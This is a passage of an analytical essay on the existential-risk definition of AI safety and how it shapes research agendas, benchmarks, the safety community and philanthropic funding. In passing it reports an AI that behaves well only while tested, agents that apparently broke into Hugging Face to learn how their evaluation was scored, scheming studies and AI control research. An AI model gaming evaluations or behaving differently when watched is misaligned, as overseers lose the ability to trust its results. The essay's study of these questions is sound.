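A defender of the narrow definition can reply that every field has unclear boundaries. Doctors disagree about whether ageing is a disease, but they agree that tuberculosis is one. An AI that kills everyone is just as clear a case of existential catastrophe, and researchers can try to prevent it without deciding whether a dictatorship that lasts 1,000 years also counts. The broad definition has unclear boundaries too, since people disagree about what counts as harm.

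This answers the puzzles about permanence and hindsight well. The borderline cases rarely affect what anybody should do, because most measures that would prevent a permanent dictatorship would also prevent a long one. It answers the objection about potential less well, because people who disagree about whether permanent stagnation is a catastrophe may also disagree about whether to accept it to prevent an AI disaster.

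It doesn't really address the argument of Kulveit and colleagues either. If they are right, research on wages, taxes and democratic institutions belongs near the centre of AI safety, though much of it has nothing to do with making any single AI system safer. Whether it belongs there depends on a disputed prediction about how AI will affect society.

The defender could accept this and say that the definition names the outcome to avoid, while researchers use evidence to identify its causes. Doctors took an interest in sewers once they learned that dirty water spreads cholera, and nobody had to redefine medicine. But the defender then can't dismiss work on jobs or bias as "not really AI safety" just because the immediate harm is small. They would have to argue that the harm is unlikely to lead to anything worse.

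## What does the definition do to research agendas?

A field that exists to prevent one outcome needs a rule for deciding which projects help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* is one such rule, and two kinds of work satisfy it.

The first kind of qualifying research studies the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and what kinds of research could make one less likely. Critics who argue that the field is working on the wrong technical problems can qualify, and Kasirzadeh's work on accumulative risk probably does. The second kind is technical research that could, if it succeeded, help humanity reduce existential risk from AI "to extremely low levels". Examples include giving AI systems objectives that don't reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources, and protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks.

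The word "technical" matters because, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a tax system that kept governments dependent on their citizens might do more to prevent an existential catastrophe than most machine learning research. An economist who studied how people could lose power to AI would meet the first condition, but one who designed that tax system would probably meet neither.

### Two papers with the same results

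Under the institute's rule, preventing disasters that aren't existential, such as collisions between self-driving cars, doesn't automatically count as AI safety work. Neither does stopping systems that predict reoffending from discriminating by race, or making AI more competent in general. Such work counts only if researchers do it as part of "a coherent plan for generalizing and applying" it to minimise existential risk.

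Suppose two teams invent the same method, which slows a car down when its vision system detects something unlike its training data, such as thick fog. They use the same code and data, and both reduce simulated collisions by 30%. Team A writes that it wants fewer crashes. Team B writes that the method could one day warn people when a very powerful AI enters a situation its training didn't prepare it for. Team B plans to test the method next on AI agents that write software, and then on more capable models. Under the rule, only Team B's paper is AI existential safety research.

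This is less absurd than it looks because research continues after a paper comes out. Next year Team A will test its cars in snow, while Team B works on software agents. Similarly, two chemists who measure how fast the same compound dissolves may be developing different products, one a heart drug and the other a paint. An institute for heart disease has good reason to ask which chemist is working on the drug.

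But if Team B never takes the next step, the only difference between the teams is a paragraph that anyone who wants the label can write. Whether research counts under the rule also depends on the plans of the people who did it, not on what others do with it. If a third researcher builds Team A's method into a plan of her own, her work counts, but Team A's paper still doesn't.

The broad definition has a milder form of the same problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also judge whether a project counts as AI safety by its aim, so their definition would exclude a team that ran the same experiments only to win a competition. But Team A would qualify without having to claim anything about systems that nobody has built.

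### From present systems to future ones

Team B's plan works only if what it learns from cars is also true of much more powerful AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that anyone who justifies experiments on present systems by their effect on future catastrophes needs an extra premise like this. Someone who studies how to oversee text-only models must assume that the same methods will work on other kinds of model. Someone who studies the inner workings of transformers, the design behind current language models, must assume that the findings will apply to whatever design replaces them.

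The premise is more plausible in some cases than in others. Medical researchers make a similar assumption when they test a drug on mice, but they later test it on people. Team A also has to assume that results from a simulator will hold on real roads, but it can check this within months. Team B's method may have to survive several generations of AI. If it has an 80% chance of still working after each change, it has a 33% chance of surviving five changes. The last step is also the hardest to check if, as Christiano feared, an AI recognises a test and behaves well until it is over.

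Supporters of near-term work can't avoid the premise either. Casper's argument that tools for today's harms will help against larger ones depends on it.

Researchers can design experiments that make the premise easier to believe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe one method, called "sandwiching" because the AI model is more capable than the people supervising it but less capable than an expert. For example, people without medical training might try to get correct diagnoses from a model, and doctors would then check the answers. If a way of questioning the model works here, researchers hope it will also work when no human expert knows the answer.

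A hospital would have little reason to run this experiment, since it could ask the doctors, but people who worry about systems that no expert can check have a much stronger reason. So the narrow definition can also encourage useful work that would look pointless to someone interested only in today's products.

### The charge of gatekeeping

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to requiring researchers to state the premise for their work to count as AI safety. They expect that only researchers who already think AI safety is about future catastrophes would state it. Two teams could then do equally useful experiments, but the field would recognize only the team that held this view. They call this "gatekeeping" and think it would make the field worse at reducing harm.

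They offer no figures on how often this happens. A defender of the narrow definition could also reply that newcomers to every field have to explain why their work is relevant, and that writing one paragraph is a small burden.

The definition burdens some researchers more than others. A member of Team A who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible can't honestly write that her work will help to prevent it. Christiano thought it somewhat dishonest to win support from people who believed his research was about car crashes, and a narrowly defined field would tempt researchers who do study car crashes to pretend that their work is about extinction.

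Reviewers could avoid some of this by judging how likely a plan is to work instead of looking for the right words. They could even supply the plan themselves when they see that a result has a use its authors missed. But they would then need a way to tell whether a project had made an existential catastrophe less likely.

### Progress against something that has never happened

Researchers can't measure progress in preventing existential catastrophes by counting them, as airlines do with accidents, and the absence of one so far is weak evidence of progress.

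If the chance of a catastrophe each year is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out a given *p* with 95% confidence, people would have to wait until this number fell to 5%. The table shows how long that takes.

| Chance of catastrophe each year | Years without one needed to rule it out |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
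| One in a million | About 3 million |

Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only annual risks above about 26%. Even this assumes a constant risk, although AI systems change every few months. A research project that cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.5% would be one of the most valuable in history, but nobody alive today would live long enough to detect the reduction from the absence of catastrophes.

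Researchers therefore have to use proxies, measurable things that they believe are connected to the risk. Most of these are benchmarks, standard tests that give each AI model a score. A benchmark can mislead them by measuring something other than safety. For example, on a test of 100 questions about handling dangerous chemicals, a small model might get 70 right and a larger one 90 because the larger one has more general knowledge. The developer could then announce a 20-point improvement in safety without having done any safety research.

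In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues ran dozens of models through a range of safety benchmarks and checked how closely the scores correlated with the models' general capabilities and training compute. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with capabilities. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could use such benchmarks to present ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety, which they called safetywashing. They wanted researchers to aim for "differential safety progress", meaning technical improvements that increase an AI's safety more than its other qualities.

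A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. For example, scores assigned by coin toss would have no correlation with capability.

Whether a high correlation is bad depends partly on what people mean by safety. If cars with better vision hit fewer pedestrians, they are safer in the engineer's sense, and it doesn't matter that the same research made them better at driving. But someone worried about existential risk may think the danger comes from capability. In that case, a developer could raise its safety score and the risk of catastrophe at the same time. Under the Future of Life Institute's rule, which reflects this worry, making AI more competent doesn't by itself count as existential safety research.

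Developers have replaced the models that Ren and colleagues tested, so their correlations may no longer hold, but researchers are still concerned about benchmarks. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and found researchers in both fields working on inflated scores, leaked test material and unsuitable measures of AI capabilities. But ethics researchers mostly want benchmarks to test whether outcomes are fair, while safety researchers want them to test whether a system performs badly, invites misuse or escapes control.

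Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, propose combining these questions. In one of their examples, a model would have to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups of people fairly. Such a test could expose cases where improving one kind of safety makes another worse. It would be a poor measure of existential risk, because a model could pass while being too weak to threaten anybody, or because it was clever enough to know what the testers wanted. A capable system may also attack the test, as OpenAI's agents apparently did when they broke into Hugging Face to find out how their evaluation was scored.

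### What AI safety researchers publish

The best evidence about the narrow definition's effects would come from an organisation that changed its definition and nothing else. The British institute changed its stated scope in 2025, but the government's priorities had changed too, so a comparison of its research before and after would be hard to interpret. Existing studies provide less direct evidence. Some count papers or map who works with whom, and others describe the community of people who worry about existential risk.

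Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research. Their database search produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by starting with 11 influential works and following citations. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't state a clear need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383, about one in seven, which they sorted by the type of risk. From the most common type to the least, the risks were:

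- **Noise and outliers:** the system copes badly with mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data.
- **Lack of monitoring:** people can't see how the system reaches its decisions or whether it is breaking rules.
- **System misspecification:** designers misunderstand what the system needs to do, or make poor choices when building it.
- **Lack of control enforcement:** the system's goals differ from what people want.
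- **Unsafe exploration:** the system does something harmful while learning by trial and error.
- **Adversarial attacks:** somebody designs inputs to fool the system or poisons its training data.
- **Non-stationary distributions:** conditions change and the system fails to adapt.
- **Undesirable behaviour:** for example, the system bypasses its own reward signal or resists correction.

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the research challenges the view of AI safety as mainly an effort to prevent existential catastrophe. They see AI safety as a continuation of the safety work engineers have long done on aircraft and power stations.

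The search method makes this conclusion more likely. It matched papers that contained a word beginning with "safe", "align" or "robust", along with some broader terms about AI. Statisticians and computer scientists have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data. A paper on sorting images when some of the labels are wrong would easily match, so it isn't surprising that noise and outliers came first. Papers also had to mention a need for safe AI, which removed some irrelevant ones, but they didn't need any connection to catastrophe. Someone who searched for "extinction" and "existential" instead would find a field that looked almost entirely devoted to existential risk.

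Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review also left out a good deal of AI safety research. They included preprints (papers posted before peer review) only when they found them through citations, and they didn't cover online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The omission probably affects work on existential risk more than other work. Many alignment researchers gather on LessWrong, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, and some publish their findings first or mainly there.

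The search ended on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, so it missed the research that followed the spread of much more capable language models.

The eight types are also hard to use as evidence about existential risk because they describe how a system goes wrong, not how much harm follows. Team A's and Team B's papers would go into the same group, although only one of them is existential safety research under the Future of Life Institute's rule. A paper on reward signals might be about factory robots, and one on unusual inputs might be part of a plan to prevent human extinction.

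Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh dealt with some of these problems in their 2026 study. They kept the 383 papers and added 1,397 from safety organisations, companies and individual researchers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and MIRI. The new papers made up more than three quarters of the safety collection, and system misspecification became the most common type of risk. Common topics in the monitoring group included instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources because they are useful for almost any purpose, and the accumulative risks that Kasirzadeh had described.

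Part of the change may come from the new classification, because one author re-sorted all the papers using a more detailed list and saw only titles and abstracts. But the comparison still suggests that any description of "the field" based on a sample of papers depends mostly on where the sample was drawn. The 2025 review is good evidence that many researchers use the language of safety for work unrelated to extinction, but it can't show that this work belongs under the name "AI safety" or that the narrow definition has pushed it aside.

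### A community with its own institutions

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the people most likely to hold the narrow definition. In a summary published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, they argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. This community draws on longtermism, the study of existential risk, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

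For their study, which appeared in 2024, Ahmed and colleagues looked at four parts of the community's work:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- safety research
- prize competitions.

They argue that these activities reinforce one another. For instance, someone might learn about existential risk on a forum, take a job a career adviser recommends, and later write research for the same forum. Forecasts could make some problems look urgent, and prizes could reward people for working on them.

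This plausibly explains how new researchers pick up a definition without anyone having to enforce it. It also helps explain why Harding and Kirk-Giannini found a gap between the broad definition researchers might accept if asked and the narrow one they apply.

But Ahmed and colleagues studied the forums, prizes and careers that people worried about existential risk had built. They were bound to find a community concerned with that risk, just as a search for "robust" was bound to find papers about noisy data. Without a similar study of people who hold the broad definition, it is hard to tell which of these habits come from the definition and which are common to any young field. Researchers in many subjects have mailing lists, prizes and mentors who pass on their priorities.

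The study appeared in a journal issue critical of the AI industry. The discussion in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* included complaints that wealthy industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. This is a reason to look for evidence from people with other views, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many of them thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but there was more opposition to this and other standard views than the interviewers had expected, and the experts were divided on many important questions. Seventeen people can't represent a whole field, and they may have been unusually willing to disagree. Still, the interviews suggest that people can belong to the AI safety community without agreeing about how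 a catastrophe would happen or what to do about it.

### Who works with whom

If the narrow definition separates research on catastrophes from research on other harms, the two groups of researchers might rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller looked for this pattern in the proceedings of 12 AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and 609 had both.

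They labelled authors in the same way, using the keywords in their papers, and studied the 4,564 who had written at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side, and call this evidence of a "schism".

The labelling method accounts for some of the 83.1%. Co-authors tend to get the same label because they have written the same papers. If five people have written only two papers, both together and both about safety, all five are labelled safety researchers, and all ten pairs of collaborators count as staying on their own side. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, but shuffling also removes the similarity in labels that comes from sharing papers. The test therefore can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from people preferring to work with their own side.

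The figure also seems to obscure how many people work on both safety and ethics. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with their own side, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. These numbers fit the overall 83.1% exactly if Roytburg and Miller counted only collaborations in which both people were labelled "safety" or "ethics". Yet 51% of the authors with at least two papers had a mix of safety and ethics papers. If Roytburg and Miller left these authors out, they ignored the people who most obviously connect the fields. If they assigned each one to a single side, the "safety" label covers many people who also write about ethics.

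Roytburg and Miller also studied the chains of co-authors that link safety researchers to ethics researchers. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ben connects Ana to Chloe. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the two groups. The share was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of the concentration has little to do with the two fields. Almost any research network depends on a few very productive authors to connect the rest.

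A better measure of separation is the share of pairs, each with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, that are connected by a chain of at most five steps. That share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The difference is real but modest, and the problem with the labels affects it too.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the narrow definition. Roytburg and Miller count work on robustness as safety research, along with work on existential risk, so their safety researchers don't all hold that definition. They also describe other reasons for the two sides to work separately. Safety researchers tend to look for technical faults in a system's objectives, while ethics researchers study the institutions around it. An engineer may find a call for "justice" too vague to use when training a model. People with such different methods might seldom write papers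 together even if everyone agreed on a broad definition.

Co-authorship also misses people who read and use each other's work. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because it shows direct collaboration, whereas a citation may mean very little. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead compared the language of the papers and found that safety abstracts had become more similar to the average ethics abstract over time. The two fields could be taking up each other's problems while their members still mostly work apart. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers using the same AI writing tools may have caused the recent part of the trend.

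They also describe how separate agendas can do damage. If one group works on fairness and another on alignment, nobody may study how the two affect each other, and each group may reinvent ideas the other already has. They recommend that the groups work together on particular shared problems, such as explaining how AI systems make decisions, without expecting to agree about everything else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further, arguing that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on social harms and catastrophes should appear in the same journals and conferences.

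### Other causes of insularity

Transformer's article reports that some computational linguists see this reinvention in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside AI models. They complain that newcomers don't engage with established conferences and so rediscover existing methods. The article also describes a small community whose members often work, live and socialise together, and warns that it may mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also supports much of the AI safety field, so the criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to the field.

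The article draws on David Krueger's account of why AI safety researchers outside universities don't publish in ordinary machine learning venues. They say that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write such papers, or are too busy. To join the AI Alignment Forum, people must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. This is more literally gatekeeping than what Harding and Kirk-Giannini had in mind, but admission depends on whether members trust a person's work rather than whether that person accepts a definition.

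The community's closeness may be most harmful where evidence is ambiguous. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who criticise studies of "scheming", in which an AI pretends to cooperate while pursuing other goals. They compare these studies to research from 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language, in which scientists who hoped for a positive result read too much into the animals' behaviour. The critics take scheming seriously but worry that a small group of authors who already expect dangerous AI will see it too easily. Researchers can't correct their views after an existential catastrophe as they can after a car crash, so their expectations have more influence on how they interpret an experiment.

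The narrow definition explains less about which projects become popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers. Google DeepMind later cut back some of its own interpretability work. Hendrycks has written extensively about catastrophic risks from AI, so he and the supporters of interpretability agree that such risks matter but disagree about methods.

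Many of the causes in Transformer's article would remain even if everyone adopted the broad definition. Until recently, most academics dismissed people who worried about existential risk as a fringe group, which gave those people a reason to build their own institutions. University laboratories can't afford to train the most advanced models. Companies restrict what their employees publish, and a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers.

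Speed may matter most, since even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which seems very long to someone who expects AGI within two years. The broad definition also covers preventing mass unemployment, and a researcher who worked on that and expected AGI just as soon would be just as impatient.

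## How does the definition affect who gets funded?

The narrow definition gives donors who want to prevent existential risk a rule for deciding whose work to fund. Paul Christiano wrote an early and unusually frank version of this rule in *Funding for alignment research* (2017). He planned to give about $120,000 that year to independent researchers, at about $10,000 a month for up to a year. Their work had to advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general, and it had to address existential risk from AI's irreversible, unintended effects on the course of society.

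He excluded both short-term problems and AI's interactions with other technologies that pose an existential risk. He probably wouldn't have paid for work to stop people from using AI to design a virus that kills everyone, so his rule was narrower than defining AI safety as the avoidance of existential risk.

Christiano told applicants that there would "naturally be a bias towards topics that I consider important", and that he would answer to nobody else. He expected to fund subjects he already understood, since those were easiest for him to judge. Among other topics, he suggested studying whether AI systems that accept correction would end up behaving acceptably even if they started out slightly wrong.

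Christiano, who no longer makes grants, also had an unusual plan for renewals. Researchers could ask him how much, in hindsight, he would have paid for their finished work, and then sell him up to half the credit for it. In his example, Alice receives $60,000 for six months. He values her results at $300,000, and she sells him 30% of the credit for $90,000 and continues for another six months. If he had valued the results at $100,000, she might not have renewed. But nobody could tell after six months whether Alice had made extinction less likely, so both the first payment and the renewal depended on what Christiano found convincing.

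### How a definition changes applications

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has applied a similar rule to far larger sums. Its *Request for Proposals* for work on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, excluded projects without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI".

Suppose a lawyer wants to study who should pay when an AI recruitment tool discriminates. Liability was on the list of eligible subjects, but her project would probably have failed the test of relevance. She could rewrite it as a study of how to make AI developers pay for very large disasters, with recruitment tools as the test case, and might still do much the same research. The new version could be honest if she believes the lessons carry over, but she has a strong reason to claim they do even if she doesn't believe it.

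The reviewers then have to assess her argument about disasters as well as her plans for studying recruitment. Coefficient Giving asked whether each project had a plausible "theory of change", an explanation of how it would make a global catastrophe less likely or less severe. Its staff considered this at the first stage, along with the applicant's track record and strategic judgement. They advised applicants to spend no more than an hour on the form. They also said applicants who knew the thinking behind Coefficient's AI grants would probably do better, although they expected many strong applicants to disagree with them.

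Reasonable reviewers can reach very different conclusions about such an argument. One might estimate a 30% chance that the lawyer finds a good liability rule, a 20% chance that the rule also works for catastrophes, and a 25% chance that a government then adopts it, which gives a 1.5% chance of success. A more hopeful reviewer might estimate 60%, 50% and 60%, which gives 18%, twelve times as high. Neither could check the answer for years. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving warns people who want to found AI safety organisations to expect "limited feedback loops".

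Published rules may matter less than they did. When the governance call closed, Coefficient moved staff time from it to finding gaps in the field. An applicant can rewrite her proposal to fit a published rule, but if grantmakers look for projects themselves, whether they find her depends on their idea of AI safety.

### What current funders pay for

Coefficient Giving's standard is global catastrophe rather than extinction, so it could pay for work to prevent a pandemic that kills 500 million people, which the narrow definition leaves out. It can apply that standard strictly. Its call for founders, *We want the world's top talent at the helm*, says that it automatically filters out submissions not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI.

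The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has several aims. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded it since 2019, and Andrew Critch sits on the board of the company that runs its grant process. Most of its grants go to reducing existential risk from AI, but in 2026 it also had a "Freedom" track on concentrations of authority and a "Fairness" track on using AI "to empower the disempowered". It held separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and applicants for the first two didn't have to connect their work to AI.

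EA Funds, a group of charitable funds with roots in effective altruism, closed its Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will mainly support work to reduce global catastrophic risks. It will also consider work on subjects such as whether digital minds could have feelings, but expects this to make up a small minority of its grants.

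The table compares these three with funders whose criteria are broader or more technical. Most of the figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its publisher, Manifund, is itself a small funder and describes many of the numbers as best guesses.

| Funder or programme | What it pays for | Latest amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Work on global catastrophic risks from AI | $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
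| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly existential risk from AI, with some broader causes | $34.3 million in 2025, $63.1 million in the main round of 2026 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Mainly global catastrophic risks from AI | About $1 million to start with in 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Academic research on "trustworthy AI" | $10 million in 2025, perhaps $20 million in 2026 |
| The British institute's Alignment Project | Alignment research | A pooled fund of over £27 million as of November 2026 |
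| AI Forge, run by the US National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA | University research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance | About $1.5 million per award in the 2026 call |

In practice the two groups of funders often support the same people. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI won commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences also contributes to the British institute's fund, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. So a project on alignment may appeal to donors who would disagree about what AI safety means.

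### Why the totals disagree

Even for one funder and one year, the total depends on what people count. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million in funding for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Manifund found $324.3 million in the public records of Coefficient's main AI fund, which leave out some grants. It then added $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, for a total of $409 million. None of these figures covers only the money for preventing extinction, and finding that amount would mean going through the grants one by one.

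*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted SFF's grantees based on their websites and estimated that 86% of the 2025 funding, about $29.5 million of $34.3 million, went to AI. Some of that money, too, may have had little to do with extinction.

The size of the whole field is even harder to estimate. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change in 2023 (some $9–15 billion) as to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security. Coefficient committed only $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, so most of the implied total must have come from other donors or from grants that Coefficient counts in other categories, such as policy.

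The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has the broadest scope of the large new funders and may change the totals most. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026. The foundation's AI programme covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it hadn't published a list of these grants, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the money would count under the narrow definition.

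### Did the definition keep a neglected subject alive?

Defenders of the definition can point out that donors who accepted it funded work that few others wanted to fund. Christiano expected his money to go to topics outside ordinary machine learning research, or to people with unusual backgrounds. The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small, speculative projects, and EA Funds says that many organisations received their first grant from it. Coefficient Giving says in *Navigators Incubator* that it favours projects that other funders and the market are likely to neglect.

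In at least one case, a government institute took up a subject after private donors had backed it. Coefficient Giving supported Redwood Research's early work on "AI control", which aims to keep safety measures effective even if an AI tries to subvert them, and it reports that the British institute now works on this too. Coefficient Giving was describing its own successes, so this is probably one of the best examples it could find.

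The donors' beliefs, rather than their definition, may have kept the subject alive. Someone who feared extinction could have paid Redwood to work on preventing it while using "AI safety" in the broad sense. The definition probably helped less, by keeping donors from comparing such projects directly with work that could show results within a year.

The claim is also much weaker for 2026 than for 2017. In October the chip company Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Anthropic and OpenAI help fund alignment research at universities and elsewhere through the British institute. Some subjects may still be neglected, but a donor can no longer assume that nobody else will pay for technical work on dangerous AI.

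### A few like-minded donors

In 2025 Coefficient admitted that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, were "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Manifund's figures add up to about $566 million for 2025, and Coefficient's $409 million is 72% of that. For 2026 the expected amounts total about $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient accounts for 54%, or 62% without the OpenAI Foundation. These totals are rough because they count some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and omit most government and company spending.

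The funds also look more independent of each other than they are, because there are several of them. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor to SFF in 2026 and provided $29.03 million of the $63.13 million in its main round. Both men also contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund whose evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz. Staff have overlapped too. EA Funds once announced that the chairs of two of its funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, would step down because they had joined Open Philanthropy and the two organisations wanted more separation.

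Very few people decide where the money goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a Coefficient employee, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. A typical grant now needs approval from two people, one of whom investigated it. This lets Coefficient move fast. For example, it approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. But if the two people share a blind spot, an applicant may have no other source for that much money.

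Coefficient Giving says it was slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was glad a smaller fund had been paying for such work in the meantime. Everyone involved cared about catastrophic risk, so a broader definition of AI safety wouldn't have prevented the delay, but having a second funder with independent judgement did limit the damage.

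Coefficient also says that Good Ventures isn't always a good fit for conservative groups working on AI policy, and that many of its grantees want most of their income to come from other donors. It has been looking for such donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all its causes. These donors might make the field less dependent on one fortune without adding much variety of opinion, since Coefficient's staff advise them too.

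This concentration is hard to blame on the definition, although the definition does discourage donors who care only about present harms. Most people considered the subject science fiction, so it was always likely to depend on the few rich people who took it seriously, whatever they called it. The donors' priorities probably also shaped what researchers thought AI safety was.

### Did it take money from work on present harms?

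If a foundation gives $10 million to prevent extinction, people harmed by biased software lose that money only if the foundation would otherwise have spent it on helping them. If it would have bought mosquito nets, people at risk of malaria lose out instead. If it would have kept the money invested, no other charity loses anything that year.

The claim that funding for existential risk has taken money from work on present harms remains unproven. Testing it would require knowing what donors would have funded otherwise, and the funders' published totals show only what they gave. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't supply that comparison either, since they reviewed research papers rather than budgets.

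Coefficient's other spending hints at what the largest donors might have done instead. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, along with global health and farm animals. In 2026, while roughly tripling its spending on AI, Coefficient also raised its funding for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help poor people, from $175 million to $1 billion. This suggests that its next choice would more likely have been fighting malaria than fighting unfair lending. It also suggests that the growth in its AI budget didn't come from cuts to its other causes, although global health might have received even more if the AI budget had stayed small.

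Displacement is more plausible when the budget for AI safety is fixed. If a government has £20 million for AI safety grants and spends £15 million on loss of control, only £5 million remains for everything else. A university with one post in AI safety faces a similar choice. In these cases the definition can affect who gets funded, because the people in charge have to decide what counts as AI safety.

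A researcher could test whether funding for existential risk displaces funding for other AI work by comparing foundations that already paid for work on bias or privacy. If the foundations that later took up existential risk cut those earlier grants, while similar foundations that never did so kept theirs, that would be good evidence of displacement. The study would have to allow for other changes, such as a new director or a fall in the stock market.

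### Would a broader definition attract more money?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest that recognising a wider range of risks would bring more people into the discussion, which "can lead to increased funding and support" for AI safety research. They offer no evidence for this prediction, but it is plausible, since a donor who thinks extinction is far-fetched may gladly pay to make hospital software safer. Schmidt Sciences and a British research council supported their paper, so there is some money for a broader view of the field.

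Some of the increase would come from counting existing donations differently. Suppose donors give $100 million a year to preventing extinction and $50 million to making AI fairer. AI safety receives $100 million under the narrow definition and $150 million under a broad one. The prediction is interesting only if changing the definition leads people to give money they would otherwise have kept or spent on something else.

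Coefficient Giving's growth shows that AI safety doesn't need a broad definition to attract money. Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, while still focusing on catastrophic risks. It considers the work urgent partly because AI is progressing rapidly and transformative systems could arrive within a few years. A broader field might have grown just as fast, or faster, for the same reasons.

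SFF comes closer to a test, since it took on new causes in 2026 and its main round was much larger than in 2025. But the growth came from Moskovitz, and there's no sign that the new causes brought him in. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put the expected distribution on Tallinn's behalf at $34.92 million, and his share of the main round in 2026 was $34.10 million. The rounds for climate, animals and self-enhancement could add $6–12 million of Tallinn's money, most of it for work that few people would call AI safety.

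Researchers could run a fairer test by describing the same fund to two similar groups of donors, to one as an effort to prevent extinction and to the other as an effort to prevent harm from AI. They would need to record how much the donors gave and where they wanted the money to go. If the broader description raised $12 million instead of $10 million, but donors wanted half of it spent on present harms, it would raise 20% more in total but 40% less for preventing extinction.

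## What does the definition do to public understanding and political support?

Critics also blame the narrow definition for effects outside the field. They say it leads people to think safety work is only about extinction, distracts them from present harms, makes people who doubt extinction forecasts reject safety measures altogether, and helps companies avoid rules on products they already sell. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a voter could believe that "AI safety" means preventing extinction and still want the government to check her bank's software.

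### Do people think safety is only about extinction?

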